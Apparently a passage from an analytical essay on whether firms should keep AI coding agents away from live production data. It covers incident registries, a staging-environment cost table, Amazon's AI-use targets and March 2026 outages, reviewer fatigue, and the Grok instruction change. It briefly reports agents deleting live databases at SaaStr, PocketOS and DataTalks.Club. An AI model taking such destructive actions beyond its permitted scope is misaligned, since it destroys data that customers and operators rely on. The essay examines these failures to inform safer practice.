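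Far fewer than 92 records involve an agent like the ones at SaaStr or PocketOS. The registry's breakdown implies that 44 concern physical machines that don't use generative AI, and in another ten the AI system didn't take the harmful action itself. That leaves 38 records, 34 of which involve real harm. Even these can't show how often separation was missing, because the registry lists the agent's access to tools as unknown in all 487 of its records.

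Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates. The registry doesn't show how many agents were running, and its contents depend on who publishes. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and firms seldom report a safeguard that worked. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Of the 25 records where a person had to approve the agent's actions, 23 describe researchers' demonstrations or reported vulnerabilities, which rarely harm anyone, however autonomous the agent is. The lower rate of real harm in the records with approval (8%, compared with 54% where the agent was fully autonomous) is therefore not evidence that approval prevents harm.

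*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) collects 62 failures of deployed agents, including 37 from 2025 and 11 from the first seven months of 2026. Telukunta and colleagues describe the record as accelerating, although 11 in seven months is a slower pace than 37 in a year. Late reporting could explain the drop. They found weaknesses in engineering operations, a broad category that includes release checks and gradual rollouts, in 49 of the 62 failures.

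That total depends on who classifies the cases. The team used two AI prompts to classify them, and an author settled disagreements. When the team added a model from another company, a review of its disagreements with the first process added 13 incidents that had been excluded, one of which the authors later removed. Many of the 62 also involve attackers, so the total isn't a count of missing test environments.

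Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gives a much higher figure, 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling agents' access to data, so it benefits from a high count.

Surveys often don't measure how many firms skip the separation. Telukunta and colleagues cite industry surveys in which about one in five large firms has a mature system for governing agents, which doesn't show how many agents can change a live database. They also scored 35 publicly described deployments, and all 35 fell in the lowest band. But they counted anything a firm hadn't published as missing, and their index gives most weight to a firm's weakest area. No firm had published evidence of monitoring how its agents affect each other, so every firm scored zero in that area.

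The accident rate depends on how many teams have given agents access to live systems, which is unknown. Suppose the registry's 34 harmful cases were the only ones. The rate would then be about 1 team in 300 if 10,000 teams had given agents this access, or about 1 in 29,000 if a million had. The real number of accidents is probably higher, since firms have little reason to publicise them, but nobody knows by how much.

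### What a second environment costs

Somebody has to pay for a separate environment and keep it in sync with production, which is harder in a large organisation. Jarmak describes codebases spread over many repositories and languages, where a full build and test takes too long to run for every change.

Suppose the environment costs $200 a month and would prevent an accident that costs the firm $150,000. It pays for itself if the monthly chance of that accident, p, is high enough that

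p × $150,000 > $200

so p has to be above about 0.13%, or one accident in roughly 62 years. A firm that gives its agent 200 tasks a day on live data would reach that level if the agent caused one such accident in 4.5 million tasks. Few firms could show that their agent is safer than that.

The result changes with the assumptions:

| Situation | Monthly cost | Loss to the firm | Environment pays above a monthly risk of |
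|---|---|---|---|
| The basic example | $200 | $150,000 | 0.13% |
| An engineer also spends five hours a month on upkeep, at $100 an hour | $700 | $150,000 | 0.47% |
| A tested backup would cut the loss | $200 | $15,000 | 1.3% |
| Customers bear 80% of the loss | $200 | $30,000 | 0.67% |
| The firm could recreate the data in an afternoon | $200 | $400 | 50% |

The engineer's time matters more than the hosting bill. The calculation also assumes that the environment would always prevent the accident. If it prevented only half of such accidents, each threshold would double. A firm that can afford only one protection should probably choose a backup that the agent can't delete, because it also helps when a person makes the mistake.

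The fourth row shows how skipping the separation can make financial sense for a firm even when it costs customers more than the firm saves. At a monthly risk of 0.3%, the expected loss is $450 a month, more than twice the cost of the environment, but the firm bears only $90 of it. By skipping the environment, the firm saves $110 a month on average, while its customers lose $360.

PocketOS's customers were in this position. They lost a working Saturday because of decisions about tokens and backups that others had made. Compensation and fines move some of the loss back to the firm, as they did at TSB. This works less well when the company is very small, because it can't pay out more than it has. If its owner would lose at most $50,000 by closing it, the threshold is 0.4% no matter how much its customers lose.

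### Defaults and new kinds of builder

Some teams skip the separation without deciding to, because of their tools' defaults. Replit originally supplied one database for both development and live use, and the easiest way to create a Railway token gave it too much access. Safer defaults probably help more than advice, because they also protect people who never read the advice.

Other developers remove a protection they already have. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code lets users control how often the agent asks for permission, and that some prefer it to ask less because that saves time. These developers notice the time saved in every session but may work for years without an accident.

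AI tools also let people build software without knowing how to run it. Beth Galetti, who runs human resources at Amazon, describes writing 100,000 lines of code with AI in *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* (Galetti, 2026). She began her career as a software developer, but she says Amazon's AI tools are also for people without a technical background. Someone who has never run a live system may not think to ask whether the test version shares its database, and SaaStr's team didn't realise that their test version did.

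Engineers told Nolan that companies are giving senior engineers' work to junior or less technical staff, and one in London said much of the resulting work often broke. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of juniors, though juniors may notice fewer of the faults.

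This evidence covers code quality, not lost databases. Experience also does not guarantee safety. Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club teaches the tool that his agent used to delete the course platform.

### Amazon: targets, outages and approvals

Amazon is the best-documented large firm. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents and unnamed employees, and Amazon disputes important parts of it.

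#### Targets for AI use

In November 2025 an internal Amazon memo made Kiro, the company's own coding agent, the recommended tool for its engineers. Amazon confirmed the memo, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, the Financial Times later reported a target for 80% of developers to use AI every week. Amazon has said it doesn't require teams to use AI tools.

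Employees also built a leaderboard called Kirorank, which ranked colleagues by how many tokens (the small units of text a model processes) they used. Some gave agents pointless tasks to raise their rank. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon told staff their usage wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers watched it anyway. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained of too little AI use.

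Amazon has since closed the leaderboard, which it described as unofficial. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for its shopping systems, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". According to heise online, a newer measure tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

Pointless tasks mostly waste money. Targets for agent use may also put live systems at risk indirectly, by giving employees a reason to hand agents work and access they would otherwise have kept, but the reports don't connect Amazon's targets to any particular outage.

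#### The outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, which draws on the Financial Times. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's report on internal documents, gives details of two:

| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers saw | Wrong delivery times at checkout | No checkout, account details or prices for about six hours |
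| Orders lost | 120,000 | 6.3 million |
| Cause in the documents | Partly Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant | A change released without the formal documentation and approval process |

The second outage lost more than 50 times as many orders as the first, and the documents attribute it to a skipped procedure. AI may have contributed to the problems that week, but firms had outages from skipped procedures long before they used agents.

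AI's role in the Amazon outages is in dispute. A briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one feature of a trend of incidents, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, Roytburg reports. Amazon may have wanted to hide AI's role, or the first draft may have been wrong.

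Amazon says none of the incidents involved code written by AI. In the one case where an engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice, Amazon attributes the scale of the damage to its own systems, which failed to contain one team's mistake.

Amazon also told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. But Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company released no data outsiders could check. Some engineers offered another explanation, telling the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages.

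The dispute also affects the statistics. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes outages in the online store and AWS to AI-assisted code. Amazon denies both points. A researcher who counts entries would still count this one as a failure of AI-written code.

#### New approval rules

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they do not need this approval.

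Amazon's documents do describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. NDTV reports that engineers working on these systems must get two people to review a change, record it in an approval tool and pass automatic reliability checks. This can be consistent with Amazon's denial, because the requirements apply to every change to these critical systems, not specifically to people who use AI.

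It is also the more sensible kind of rule, because a deleted table does the same damage whoever wrote the command, and reviewers may not be able to tell how much of a change came from an AI tool. But a new rule helps only if people can't get around it. According to Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an Amazon document traced some of the failures to two-person approval that was missing or bypassed.

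#### The October guideline

In October 2026 Amazon revised its description of a software engineer's job to emphasise results over the use of AI. In a memo to staff, reproduced by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, senior engineers call measures such as token use "deeply flawed" and warn that using them as targets does harm. They add that these measures still correlate well with results.

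Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that the memo invites engineers to report work that AI doesn't help with, but also advises managers to look at the 10% of staff who use AI least to find teams resisting it. An engineer who keeps an agent away from a live database for good reasons could end up in that group. The revision is still better than a token leaderboard, because a firm that measures long-term results should eventually weigh an outage against the speed that led to it.

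### Reviewers who tire, and reviews that people bypass

Firms that skip the separation often rely on a person to approve the agent's actions. Amazon's most senior security engineer says this kind of oversight breaks down under repetition because people are inconsistent (Hembree, 2026, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*).

The approval rules that Waghmare and Sufi tested interrupted a person about 1.6 times per run. At 200 runs a day, that is about 320 requests, and reviewing them takes 2 hours and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the reviewer approves harmless requests for about a month before seeing a dangerous one, and by then has little reason to expect it.

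An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people "stop reviewing the code altogether". Those who do review it may still miss problems. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells a code review tool, described AI-written code that looked valid and could have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the company's live database.

Telukunta and colleagues recommend asking for approval only when an action could have serious consequences, which would make each request more worth reading. Under this rule, a separate environment also becomes more useful, because an agent working on a disposable copy needs no approval until its changes are ready for production.

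Changes can also reach production without any review. On 14 May 2025 somebody at xAI changed the live instructions for Grok, the company's chatbot, which answers users on the social network X. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and monitor the answers around the clock.

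A model's instructions are live configuration, much like the file that crashed CrowdStrike's customers' computers, and one edit can affect every user at once. xAI had a review rule, but an employee could apparently still change Grok's live instructions without following it. As far as xAI's account goes, no customer data was lost and no agent made the change. By the company's own explanations, this was the second such case in three months. In February, it had blamed an employee for an unapproved change that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

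### Past luck taken as proof of safety

A team that has used an agent on live data for a year without trouble may conclude that the arrangement is safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the seals in the booster rockets. The shuttles came back safely, so the engineers gradually began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, they mostly followed the rules while the standard for what was normal changed.

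A year without accidents is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each month has the same independent chance of an accident, 12 clean months are compatible with a monthly risk of up to 22%, by the method used earlier for clean test runs. The environment in the basic example pays for itself at a monthly risk of 0.13%. Showing that the risk was below that level would take about 187 years without an accident, and the model, the data and the agent's tasks would change many times in that period.

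Firms also learn little from other people's near misses. Of the 92 failures in the registry that involved no attacker, only five did no real harm. Near misses are surely more common than that, but a developer who stops an agent just in time has little reason to report it publicly.

### When skipping it makes sense

For an early prototype, a separate environment may cost more than it saves. If a founder is trying out an idea with invented orders and could rebuild them in an afternoon, the last row of the break-even table applies, and the environment is worth $200 a month only if the chance of an accident in a given month is above 50%. The same holds for data that a program can download or calculate again. In these cases the live system is almost a sandbox, as long as the agent can't reach anything else from it.

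Speed is a stronger argument for skipping staging, and it applies to established products too. Suppose testing in staging delays each of ten monthly releases by a day, and each release would earn $500 a day. The delay costs $5,000 a month, 25 times as much as the environment, and raises the break-even risk from 0.13% to about 3.5%. Nolan notes that small teams can also move fast and absorb mistakes, while one bad release at Amazon can affect millions of customers. Speed has value even at Amazon. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that an AWS team took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

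How much time AI tools save is uncertain. Roytburg reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer had become five to ten times more productive. According to Nolan, a September 2025 report by the consultancy Bain found only modest savings. A team that overestimates the gain will also overestimate how much productivity it gives up by testing.

The argument from speed is mainly against slow tests, not isolation. A team can release to a few users without waiting for staging and still deny the agent any credential that can delete live data. This delays only the few tasks that need one. Skipping a faithful copy of production makes sense much more often than letting an agent delete production data.

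The case for skipping the separation also weakens once a prototype holds other people's data, which can happen without a deliberate decision. SaaStr's application already held real people's records after nine days of building. A builder therefore needs the second database before entering the first real record, which may be well before launch.
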